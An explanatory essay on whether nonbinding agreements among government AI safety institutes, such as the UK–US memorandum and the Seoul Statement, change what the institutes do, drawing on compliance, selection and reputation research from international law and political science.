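# Do Nonbinding Agreements Among AI Safety Institutes Change What the Institutes Do?

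## The institutes and the agreements they have signed

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies how they could cause harm. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these institutes, whose members meet, test models together and publish guidance on methods. They cooperate under memoranda of understanding and joint statements that no court can enforce. AI companies have also made public safety promises that are legally unenforceable.

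The institutes cooperate a great deal, but they might have done so without signing anything. They study the same few models from the same few companies, and one institute can reuse another's tests with little extra work. Some are also very small (the US institute had around a dozen staff in 2024), so they have reason to share work. An outside observer therefore can't tell whether the agreements caused the cooperation.

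### What makes an agreement nonbinding

A nonbinding agreement is a written understanding between governments, agencies or companies that creates no legal duty to perform. When a state breaks a treaty, international law allows the injured state to claim reparations or take countermeasures, but breaking a nonbinding agreement has no legal consequences. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), the fullest study of US practice, uses this definition.

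Agencies commonly use a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which lists what each side intends to do and is usually nonbinding. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure describes such memoranda as making political commitments, not legal ones. But a document's title alone doesn't determine whether it is binding. Dalton (1994), a US State Department lawyer, wrote in *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* that this depends on the parties' intent, as shown by their language. Governments sometimes disagree about whether the same document is binding. In the 1990s the United States regarded certain defence MoUs as binding, while its partners (Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom) did not.

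Drafters therefore signal their intent through vocabulary. The State Department advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a nonbinding text and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to". British practice is similar. According to Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the UK Foreign Office, a nonbinding text uses "arrangement" or "understanding" where a treaty uses "agreement". Many drafters ignore the advice, and 45% of the formal nonbinding agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected contain "shall".

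Soft law is a wider term that covers standards, declarations and agreements that guide conduct without binding anyone. Scholars often extend it to texts that are vague or require very little. Bradley and colleagues distinguish being nonbinding from being vague or undemanding. The distinction is useful because a nonbinding agreement can be precise and demanding, while a treaty can require very little.

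A nonbinding agreement can still lead to binding law. Bank regulators have written the nonbinding Basel Accords into binding domestic rules, and the US Congress passed a statute to carry out a nonbinding scheme against conflict diamonds.

### Why agencies choose this form

Nonbinding agreements appeal to agencies mainly because they are faster to conclude. A US agency that wants a binding agreement needs the State Department's permission to negotiate it and again to conclude it, and the text is then reported to Congress. At the U.S. Department of Commerce, which houses the US institute, the general counsel makes the initial judgement on whether a document falls under these rules. A nonbinding text avoids most of this process. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the commission emails its drafts to the State Department's treaty office, which replies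 that they are fine or perhaps asks the commission to "change 'shall' to 'intend to,'" and the commission then goes ahead.

Agencies also choose nonbinding agreements because their own powers and money are limited. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said her agency often has no dedicated funding or legislative mandate for what it plans with foreign partners, so it prefers a text it can abandon if its budget shrinks. Many foreign agencies can sign only nonbinding arrangements on their own authority. According to an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this is true of agencies in Canada, Australia and India, and taking the matter higher "can take years". A lawyer in the Justice Department's antitrust division called nonbinding agreements "trust-building exercises" with partners the division does not yet know well.

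Nonbinding agreements are less credible than binding ones. A former State Department lawyer recalled that the United States preferred binding agreements when it wanted the other country "to pay attention". Bradley and colleagues think the lost credibility matters little where the parties' interests already converge and they only need to settle how to work together, which seems to describe the safety institutes. An agreement's own effect is also hardest to see in that situation, because the parties would want to cooperate without it.

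Nobody knew how common such agreements were before the 2023 study, because the US government kept no central record. Bradley and colleagues searched the websites of 82 agencies and offices, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments. They collected more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements from 34 agencies, plus more than 800 joint statements from the White House and the State Department. This is an undercount, because the Defense Department alone identified some 6,000 documents that might fit the request and had handed over only several hundred when the study went to press.

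Among the formal agreements, 57% concern regulatory cooperation, 53% the exchange of information, and 20% research and technical cooperation. The number of nonbinding agreements signed each year rose over three decades, faster from the late 2000s, while binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under President Clinton to 148 under President Obama. Some of the rise could be due to gaps in the records, since old files are harder to find. But nearly all the officials the professors interviewed said their agencies relied on nonbinding agreements more than before, and so did all but one of the foreign experts who answered a survey. In Mexico, 70% of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are now nonbinding.

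So the safety institutes' choice of a nonbinding form reveals little about how serious they were. It is what agencies normally do.

### What the institutes are

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The US institute dates from the same month, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a distinct type of technical government body that is concerned with the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers. They cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

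The institutes mainly evaluate AI models by giving them tasks to find out what they can do, such as whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, help write standards, and bring governments and companies together.

Other governments later set up bodies that resemble the first three to varying degrees. The table shows the situation in 2024, as Araujo and colleagues recorded it.

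| Jurisdiction | Body | Main work | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | Unclear |
| European Union | AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |
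| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set up in 2022; later funding unclear |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

The sums cover different periods, so they can't be compared year for year, but the institutes' resources clearly differ widely. The differences in their powers matter more. The EU's AI Office regulates the EU's entire AI market and can write a testing method developed with its partners into binding rules, while the British, American and Japanese institutes can only recommend one.

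In 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By November the US centre's initials were CAISSI. Because the official names keep changing, "the UK institute" and "the US institute" are the simplest names to use.

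### The main documents

Five events mark out the institutes' cooperation on paper.

- 1–2 November 2023: at Bletchley Park, 28 countries (China among them) and the European Union endorse a declaration on AI risk. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of the most advanced AI.
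- 1 April 2024: the United Kingdom and the United States agree a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their institutes.
- 21 May 2024: at a second summit, ten countries and the European Union adopt the Seoul Statement of Intent.
- November 2024: institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union meet in San Francisco and launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US institute as first chair.
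- December 2025: after a meeting in San Diego, the members rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom becomes its coordinator. The announcement is the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

The Network kept its members when it dropped "safety" from its name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026), a post from the UK's AISI, lists the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

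The multilateral texts commit their signatories to very little. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding. The steps "may include" sharing information about models or building tests together, "where appropriate". The leaders state only a "shared ambition" to develop the Network. It is hard to imagine conduct that would breach any of this. In a press release the same day, the UK government nonetheless announced that the statement "has committed nations to work together" to launch a network, which is much stronger than anything the leaders signed.

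The Network's founding members did not match the signatories of the Seoul Statement. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the statement the Network's founding document, but Germany and Italy signed it and were not founding members, while Kenya was a founding member and had not signed. This is modest evidence against the idea that the Seoul signatures determined who would cooperate.

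The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted in San Francisco uses similar language. The members "aim to advance AI safety" and intend the Network to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation". The firmer promises that week were about money, and an auditor could check them. According to the fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years for research on AI-generated content, and Australia A$2.2 million a year. But these were national spending decisions that the governments announced at the launch, and neither figure is based on the Seoul Statement.

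### The UK–US memorandum, clause by clause

The memorandum of April 2024 is more specific than the multilateral texts and deals directly with what two institutes will do. The public account of it is a one-page note from the UK government, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Nearly all its promises use the verb "intend", as the State Department's drafting advice recommends.

The institutes first say they intend to develop "an interoperable programme of work", meaning research plans that fit together. The note includes no test of interoperability, so nobody could show that they had failed. They also promise to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, "including the underpinning methodologies, infrastructures and processes". An outsider could look for a method that both institutes publish and use, but the note sets no date, so years of talks would still count as developing a shared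 approach.

In the only promise that includes a number, the two institutes intend to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This promise can be checked, but it is also easy to keep. The institutes can obtain a publicly accessible model without any special favour from its developer, and the note sets no deadline and does not require them to publish the results. A test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they led with Singapore's institute and reported that November, is enough to satisfy it.

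The institutes also intend to collaborate on technical research. A single joint paper would fulfill that intention, and perhaps a workshop would too. One purpose of the research is "sociotechnical policy alignment", which the note does not explain.

The promise to "explore personnel exchanges" is the weakest of the set, because the institutes can keep it without exchanging any staff. There may be a legal reason for the word "explore." An official at the Federal Aviation Administration told Bradley and colleagues that his agency's legal guidance requires a binding agreement whenever money or personnel change hands. Lawyers at the Commerce Department may take a similar view, though this is a guess. If they do, a nonbinding agreement could not have promised much more than to explore exchanges.

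Information sharing is probably the most important promise, and outsiders can hardly check whether the institutes keep it. The institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The condition about contracts could exclude a lot, because the institutes see unreleased models under agreements with the companies that build them, and a confidentiality term in such an agreement would override the memorandum. If the UK institute withheld a finding from its American partner, outsiders would not know that it had, or whether a contract had required it to.

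The partners "remain committed" to developing similar collaborations with other countries, and they intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing. The first promise can be partly checked, because governments tend to announce agreements. The United Kingdom published a partnership with Canada on 20 May 2024, and the Network followed in November. But the note sets no target, and "remain" implies that the commitment already existed. Both governments had resolved at Bletchley, five months before the memorandum, to support an international research network, so later agreements with third countries are poor evidence that the memorandum changed anything. The promise on standards has no target either, although a government's absence from the relevant committees would be visible.

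All of this relies on a note that "summarises key elements" of the memorandum, which may contain more. Among the US agreements in the Bradley study that are expressly labelled nonbinding, 84% have a clause on termination or withdrawal and 72% have a procedure for amendments. The note mentions neither, so it doesn't show whether the two governments agreed to them.

The United Kingdom usually releases less than a summary of this kind. According to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQ Treaties* (2024), it does not publish its MoUs or register them with the United Nations. American rules have become somewhat more open. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Secretary of State has had to send Congress the text of "qualifying non-binding instruments" since September 2023. These are agreements that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, and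 any that the senior members of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. A technical partnership between two new institutes may or may not have qualified. The joint test is the firmest promise in the summary, but the memorandum itself may contain a firmer one.

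## How to tell whether an agreement changed behaviour

The UK and US institutes kept their promise to run a joint test, but they might have run it anyway. Political scientists have argued for thirty years about how to tell whether a promise made the difference. Nearly all their evidence comes from treaties, so their findings may not apply to nonbinding agreements. Researchers can still use their methods, because studying either kind of agreement requires working out what a government would have done without it.

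### Keeping a promise and changing course

A party complies with an agreement when its actions match the terms, whatever the cause. The agreement's effect is the difference between what the party does and what it would have done without the agreement. Both differ from solving the underlying problem. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) notes that a badly designed agreement can have high compliance and little impact on the problem it addresses. For example, according to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

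A party can also comply fully with an agreement without changing what it does. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that the United States had no launchers under construction at the time, so it could keep this part of the agreement by carrying on as before.

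The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a large effect despite poor compliance. Downs and colleagues report that scholars consider it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, and also the one with the most compliance problems. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Two American aircraft carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. But the United States had started building both ships as battle cruisers, and converted them to carriers because the treaty barred it from finishing them as planned. The signatories also scrapped or cancelled dozens of other large warships. A count of breaches would list the two carriers as failures, even though the treaty changed what kind of ships they became.

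It is also hard to calculate a rate of compliance from a count of breaches, because nobody knows what total to compare the breaches with. Chayes and Chayes ask how Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They conclude that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with international agreements.

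### Why high compliance may mean little

Chayes and Chayes assume that governments generally mean to keep their agreements. Officials don't have time to weigh the pros and cons of every promise again, so they tend to follow the rule they have. Many agencies also have a say before a government signs an agreement, and the officials who negotiate it may later have to carry it out.

On this view, which Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, few breaches are deliberate. Many come from ambiguous wording. A 1972 treaty required the Soviet Union to place certain radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether the treaty allowed this. Other breaches happen because governments lack the capacity to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change what power stations and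 drivers do, which takes regulators, scientists and money. Some breaches are only delays, because social and economic changes take time. The school's remedies are clearer texts, technical help and more openness about what each party is doing.

The enforcement school holds that demanding agreements need some threat of punishment. Some of its members accept that compliance is high and punishment rare, but they object that governments choose which agreements to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

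They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, so her count of mistakes means little unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

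For agreements, the counterpart of difficulty is depth, which is how far a party would have to depart from what it would do anyway to comply. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth from the situation at signing or the trend before it, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

They use a model of two trading countries to show why deeper agreements need stronger punishments. Without a treaty, each country charges a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The countries comply only because a cheated partner would stop cooperating for a while. A 5% cut needs the threat of a punishment lasting two periods, and even a permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on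 the values they chose for the model, but the argument needs only the general pattern.

Their historical evidence is more mixed. They say that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. This might mean that the treaty changed little, or that companies made the cuts because they expected it. Trade supports their argument better. As the rules became more demanding, governments also made punishment easier. Under the World Trade Organization, a country that wins a dispute may retaliate unless every member objects.

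Oil tankers are perhaps the clearest example. From 1954 to 1978, limits on dumping oil at sea had little success, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal level. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But equipment is also much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the result partly supports the managerial school too.

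Some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, for instance, cut strategic warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the earlier trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

The two schools also disagree about why governments break agreements. Downs and colleagues find it implausible that European governments subsidised wheat flour and pasta because trade rules were ambiguous. They argue that everyone understood the rules and that governments gave in to domestic interest groups. Chayes and Chayes wrote three years earlier, but their article partly answers the wider charge of shallowness. They argue that governments often discover what they want while negotiating. If so, an agreement that matches everyone's interests at signing may already have had an effect during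 the talks, which a comparison starting at signing would miss. They also defend loose agreements as a possible first step towards taking a problem more seriously.

Whether an agreement between safety institutes can change their behaviour without punishment depends largely on whether they have a reason to cheat. If two institutes want their test results to be comparable, they need a common format, and neither gains by secretly using another. An agreement on the format could therefore change what both do, even if neither would be punished for breaking it. An institute has more reason to break a promise to share findings that embarrass a domestic AI company, because sharing them would hurt the institute. The enforcement school's argument applies much more to that kind of promise than to a common format.

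### The dispute over Article VIII

Selection is the tendency of parties to sign agreements that call for what they already do or plan to do. The best-known attempt to measure it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Article VIII legally binds the governments that accept it, so it provides little direct evidence about nonbinding agreements. It is useful here because two researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

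A government that accepts the IMF's Article VIII promises not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports and interest. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting, but once it accepts, it can't formally withdraw its acceptance. The IMF encourages countries to accept when it thinks they are ready, but offers no direct reward. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that acceptance changes behaviour because breaking the promise would damage a government's reputation with investors.

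The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for those that had not, a raw gap of 50 percentage points. Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the countries, such as economic growth and currency reserves, and still found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions.

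Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined this result. She first looked at governments' behaviour before they signed, and found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. In those last four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF's practice helps explain this, because the Fund usually urged members to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

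Statistical controls can't fully solve the problem, because some causes don't appear in any dataset. Suppose a new government is converted to free-market economics. It lifts the restrictions and then signs Article VIII. An ordinary regression will credit the treaty with a change that came from the conversion. Von Stein dealt with this by estimating the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict. In simplified form, her model is:

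- tendency to sign = measured factors + *μ*
- tendency to restrict = measured factors + *ε*

*μ* and *ε* stand for the factors missing from the data. Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories, so that the same factor could matter more for one group than the other. If *μ* and *ε* are unrelated, an ordinary regression estimates the treaty's effect correctly. If the missing factors that make a government more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict, *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated, and the regression exaggerates the treaty's effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, she estimated this correlation at −0.53 for signatories, a statistically strong result, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be due to chance. After correcting for this correlation, she concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

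Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both select its members and constrain them, so evidence of selection is not evidence against an effect. They also object that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. In their view, selection bias explains little of the difference between the two results.

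The fall in restrictions before signing is more persuasive than the corrected estimate because anyone can see it in the data without accepting the model. Still, governments may have signed because they had already liberalised, or they may have liberalised so that they could sign with a good reputation. Von Stein prefers the first explanation, partly because governments restricted payments more in the years after signing than in the year they signed. She also found that, long before they joined, signatories behaved differently from countries that never signed, which suggests they were a different kind of country all along. These are good reasons, but they don't rule out that some governments liberalised because they wanted to sign.

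### A worked example

A smaller invented example shows how researchers can make a first correction for selection. Suppose ten countries sign an agreement to publish their test results and ten others don't.

| Group | Doing it before | Doing it after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten signatories | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Ten non-signatories | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Afterwards, 90% of the signatories publish and 40% of the non-signatories do. A press release could cite that gap of 50 points as proof of success. But the gap was already 50 points before anyone signed, and both groups then rose by 10. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

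(90 − 80) − (40 − 30) = 0 points

This estimate assumes that, without the agreement, the signatories would have changed as much as the non-signatories did. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and it could be wrong for several reasons.

The non-signatories may have copied the signatories. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, warns that countries outside a treaty can adopt its norms, which makes the treaty look weaker than it is. If the one new publisher among the non-signatories started because of the agreement, and no one in either group would have changed without it, the true effect is 10 points in each group.

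The starting date could also be wrong. Suppose that two of the eight early publishers had started publishing a year before signing, to qualify. Measured from before those two started, the number of signatories that publish rose from six to nine. If the number of non-signatories that publish still went from three to four, the estimated effect is 20 points. The Article VIII case has the same problem, because most of the change came before the signature.

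Only two signatories weren't already publishing, so only they could improve. One of them started, as did one of the seven non-signatories that weren't publishing. Comparing these shares gives a positive effect from the same table, but with so few countries, the result depends on what a single one did.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members, and few comparable bodies exist outside it, so there are too few institutes for a statistical comparison to settle much. Better evidence will usually come from records of what an institute had planned before it signed, who proposed changing the plan, and what reason they gave at the time.

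### Form, substance and review

Being nonbinding is only one feature of an agreement, and it may not be the most important. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three features:

- form: whether the agreement is legally binding
- substance: how much change it demands
- review: whether anyone monitors what the parties do and responds to failures

Raustiala treats form as either binding or nonbinding, while substance and review vary by degree. The three can combine in any way. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on nuclear weapons, which the White House said would codify "the deep reductions announced by President Bush" and by President Putin. Both presidents had announced their cuts before making them law, so the treaty's legal form doesn't by itself show that it added anything. Raustiala also points out that agreements rarely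 require the same amount of change from every member. Powerful states tend to shape the terms to suit themselves, so an agreement can be shallow for them and deep for weaker members.

Making an agreement nonbinding may sometimes help. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, eds., 1998) collects case studies in which some nonbinding agreements did more than binding ones. The main example is the North Sea, where binding conventions had covered pollution since the 1970s, with slow results. In 1987 the ministers of the surrounding countries issued a nonbinding declaration with the goal of cutting the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching vulnerable waters by about half by 1995. Most countries missed the nitrogen target, but the declaration's goals were much more demanding than the conventions', and several governments tightened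 their domestic rules in response.

The editors argue that ministers will accept an ambitious target more readily if missing it doesn't break the law, especially when they don't yet know what it will cost. High-level conferences and regular progress reviews then keep pressure on governments to meet the target. This is plausible, though the North Sea case can't prove it. In 1988 a huge algal bloom and the deaths of thousands of seals alarmed the public, and that alarm alone might have led governments to act.

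The explanation also implies that making an agreement nonbinding is an advantage only when governments use it to promise more. The institutes promise little in their published texts, and the UK government's note on the UK–US memorandum includes no promise to review progress.

### Four levels of effect

An agreement's effects can range from an extra meeting to a delayed product launch. It helps to separate them into four levels, because each level needs its own evidence. At every level, a researcher has to show that a change happened and that the agreement contributed to it.

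| Level | Example | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that the agreement mattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An activity takes place | Two institutes test a model together | Dated announcements or agendas | Neither had planned it before, or it needed the agreement to go ahead |
| A shared output results | The institutes publish a common testing method | The document itself | Neither would have produced it alone |
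| An institute changes its own practice | An institute uses the method in its routine tests | Its procedures before and after | Records show that it adopted the method from its partners |
| A government or developer decides differently | A developer delays a release or a government writes a new rule | The decision and its date | The people who decided relied on the institutes' work, and other causes don't explain the decision |

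Institutes can keep an agreement without making lasting changes to their procedures. For example, the UK and US institutes could run a joint test, publish the results, and then return to their old procedures, and they would still have kept their promise on joint testing.

The evidence also becomes harder to get further down the table. Institutes tend to announce meetings and reports, so outsiders can usually confirm these. To confirm a change in practice, outsiders need to compare two versions of an institute's procedures, which it may never have published. Records of a developer's decision are often confidential, and the developer may have had several reasons to act, including its own tests and the law. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a developer that adds a safeguard a week after a joint test might have planned it months earlier. Only the developer's internal records or the people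 involved could show whether the test changed the decision.

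## Reputation as a reason to keep a nonbinding promise

Outsiders can rarely see the records that would show why an institute kept a promise, so it helps to know what reasons an institute could have for keeping one that no court will enforce. The usual explanation in the academic literature is reputation. A party that breaks its word may find it harder to make agreements later, because others who learn what it did may be less willing to cooperate with it.

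*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) also discusses two other possible reasons to keep a nonbinding promise. These are reciprocity, where one side stops performing because the other has, and retaliation, where the injured side punishes the other at some cost to itself. Reciprocity can sustain a nonbinding arrangement without reputation. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear arms, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan nonetheless said his country would respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed them for several years.

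Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, point out that researchers often attribute any cooperation they find to reputation and then recommend more openness, so that more potential partners hear about breaches. But if a party keeps its word only because its partner would otherwise stop cooperating, telling outsiders about breaches won't give it more reason to comply.

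### From a broken promise to a worse deal

Reputation works in four steps. A party makes a promise that others know about. It breaks the promise, and they find out. They then consider the party less reliable. In later negotiations, they offer it worse terms or refuse to deal with it. If any of these steps fails, the breach does not damage the party's reputation.

A simple condition from the theory of repeated games puts the steps together. A party that weighs only its own costs and benefits keeps its promise if

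C ≤ p · L · δ/(1 − δ)

- C is the cost of keeping the promise
- p is the chance that others notice a breach
- L is what the party loses in each later period if they notice
- δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the party gives to each period compared with the one before

The last term is the present value of losing L in every period from the next one onwards, which is L(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = Lδ/(1 − δ).

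Suppose that C is 10, L is 2 and δ is 0.9. Then δ/(1 − δ) is 9, so the party loses 18 in total if others notice a breach. If the chance that they notice is 50%, the expected loss is 9, which is less than the 10 the party would give up by keeping the promise, so it breaks the promise. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 14.4 and the party keeps the promise. The party switches from breaking the promise to keeping it when the chance rises above about 56%.

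In practice, p has to be the probability that outsiders both see the conduct and recognise it as a breach. The accused party will usually have an explanation. Guzman and Meyer note that without a neutral adjudicator, the injured party can't credibly show others that its partner was at fault. They conclude that reputation deters too few breaches.

### When observers change their minds

Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* (2006) describes in more detail the third step, in which observers revise their view of a party. Guzman was responding to Goldsmith and Posner, two law professors who doubted that treaties could solve problems among many countries. He accepts their assumption that states are rational and purely self-interested, but argues that even such states would often comply, because a state with a reputation for keeping promises can get more in exchange for them. He applies nearly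 the same argument to agreements that are not formal treaties.

In his model, observers know roughly what a state would gain by breaking a promise. They expect a state with a good reputation to keep its word if that gain is less than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to do so only if the gain is less than a smaller amount, Y. Their opinion of a state changes only when it surprises them. Suppose that X is 12, Y is 6, and the gain from breaking a promise is 10. A state with a good reputation would damage it by breaking the promise. A state with a bad reputation would lose nothing by breaking the promise, because observers expect that, but would improve its reputation by keeping it.

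A party gains no reputation from keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Nobody would trust Iceland more for keeping it. A state can also break a promise without losing reputation. If a civil war makes it unsafe for officials to enforce an environmental treaty, other countries expect the failure, so they learn nothing new from it.

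This limits what parties can gain from agreeing to do what they already do. Well-informed observers will give them little credit, even for perfect compliance. An institute that would have tested a public AI model anyway doesn't prove itself reliable by testing it under a memorandum. The reputation model assumes, however, that observers know what the institute would have done otherwise, and the Article VIII dispute showed that this is hard to establish even with thirty years of data.

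Guzman treats reputation as one more reason for a state to comply. It will sometimes change a close decision, but it will make no difference when the state has a strong enough reason to break its word.

### Why parties choose the weaker promise

If a treaty puts more of a state's reputation at stake than a nonbinding agreement does, it should also be more credible. Guzman and Meyer therefore ask why states negotiate an agreement and then declare it nonbinding, and they offer four explanations.

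The simplest reason to keep a nonbinding promise is coordination. Sometimes parties only need to settle on the same choice, and none of them gains by departing from it afterwards. Any shared point of reference, which game theorists call a focal point, is then enough. For example, once the International Olympic Committee picks a host city, the losing cities don't stage rival games. Guzman and Meyer also cite a memorandum on port inspections, which harmonises how its 27 members check ships for safety and pollution.

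Their example of competition agencies is closer to the safety institutes. These agencies often sign nonbinding memoranda that mostly concern sharing information. The terms are modest, nearly every meaningful commitment is discretionary, and the agencies have little reason to break the agreements. In the condition above, C is close to zero, so an agency would keep its promise even if nobody would notice a breach.

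Guzman and Meyer consider coordination the least interesting of their explanations, because a treaty would produce the same compliance. But an agreement to coordinate can still have an effect. For example, if two institutes each prefer their own format for test results, they might never settle on a common one without an explicit agreement.

The second explanation, loss avoidance, concerns promises that a party might later want to break. When a party breaks an ordinary contract, a court can order it to compensate the other, so one gains what the other loses. When a state loses reputation by breaking a treaty, its partner gains nothing from that loss. A treaty therefore prevents some breaches but increases the loss from those that still occur.

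Suppose that a noticed breach causes a loss of 2 per period if the promise is nonbinding and 3 if it is in a treaty, with p at 0.5 and δ at 0.9. The expected loss is 9 for the nonbinding promise and 13.5 for the treaty.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Nonbinding agreement | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Kept | Kept |
| 10 | Broken | Kept |
| 15 | Broken | Broken, with an expected loss 4.5 higher |

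Parties should prefer a treaty if they mostly expect cases like the middle row, and a nonbinding agreement if they mostly expect cases like the bottom row, because there a treaty would only add to the damage.

Guzman and Meyer call their third explanation delegation. Parties that expect circumstances to change may want a leading member to be able to revise the rules by openly departing from them, without needing everyone's consent for each amendment. The 45-member Nuclear Suppliers Group had nonbinding guidelines that ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India without going to the group first. Several members objected, but the group accepted the change in September 2008. The low penalty that makes this kind of revision possible also does less to deter cheating, and an outsider may struggle to tell the two apart.

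The fourth explanation covers rulings by international tribunals and standards from international organisations that interpret binding rules but do not bind most states. The International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in a case between Nicaragua and the United States bound only those two countries, but it still shapes how other states understand the right to defend an ally. This explanation fits the institutes least, because they are not interpreting a treaty.

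The institutes' agreements seem to be mainly about coordination. If so, reputation matters only for the minority of promises that an institute might want to break.

### One reputation or several

The condition above treats L as a single number, as if a breach made every future partner more wary. The political scientist Downs and the mathematician Jones think this exaggerates the loss. Most states have kept some kinds of agreement much better than others, and partners would be irrational to ignore this. Someone who hires a teenager to build a website and finds that he can't program might still trust him to house-sit if he has done that well before.

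According to Downs and Jones, observers who see a party break an agreement should revise their expectations only for agreements that the party values no more than the broken one and that become harder or easier to keep when circumstances change in similar ways. For instance, the United States fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills. Officials in each organisation knew about the country's record with the other, but based their plans on its record with their own.

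The condition about value means that reputation protects powerful states best in agreements where a party can cheat one partner without cheating the rest. A party will abandon an agreement it values little if keeping it becomes slightly harder, so a major partner learns almost nothing from a breach against a minor one. Other minor partners have more reason to worry.

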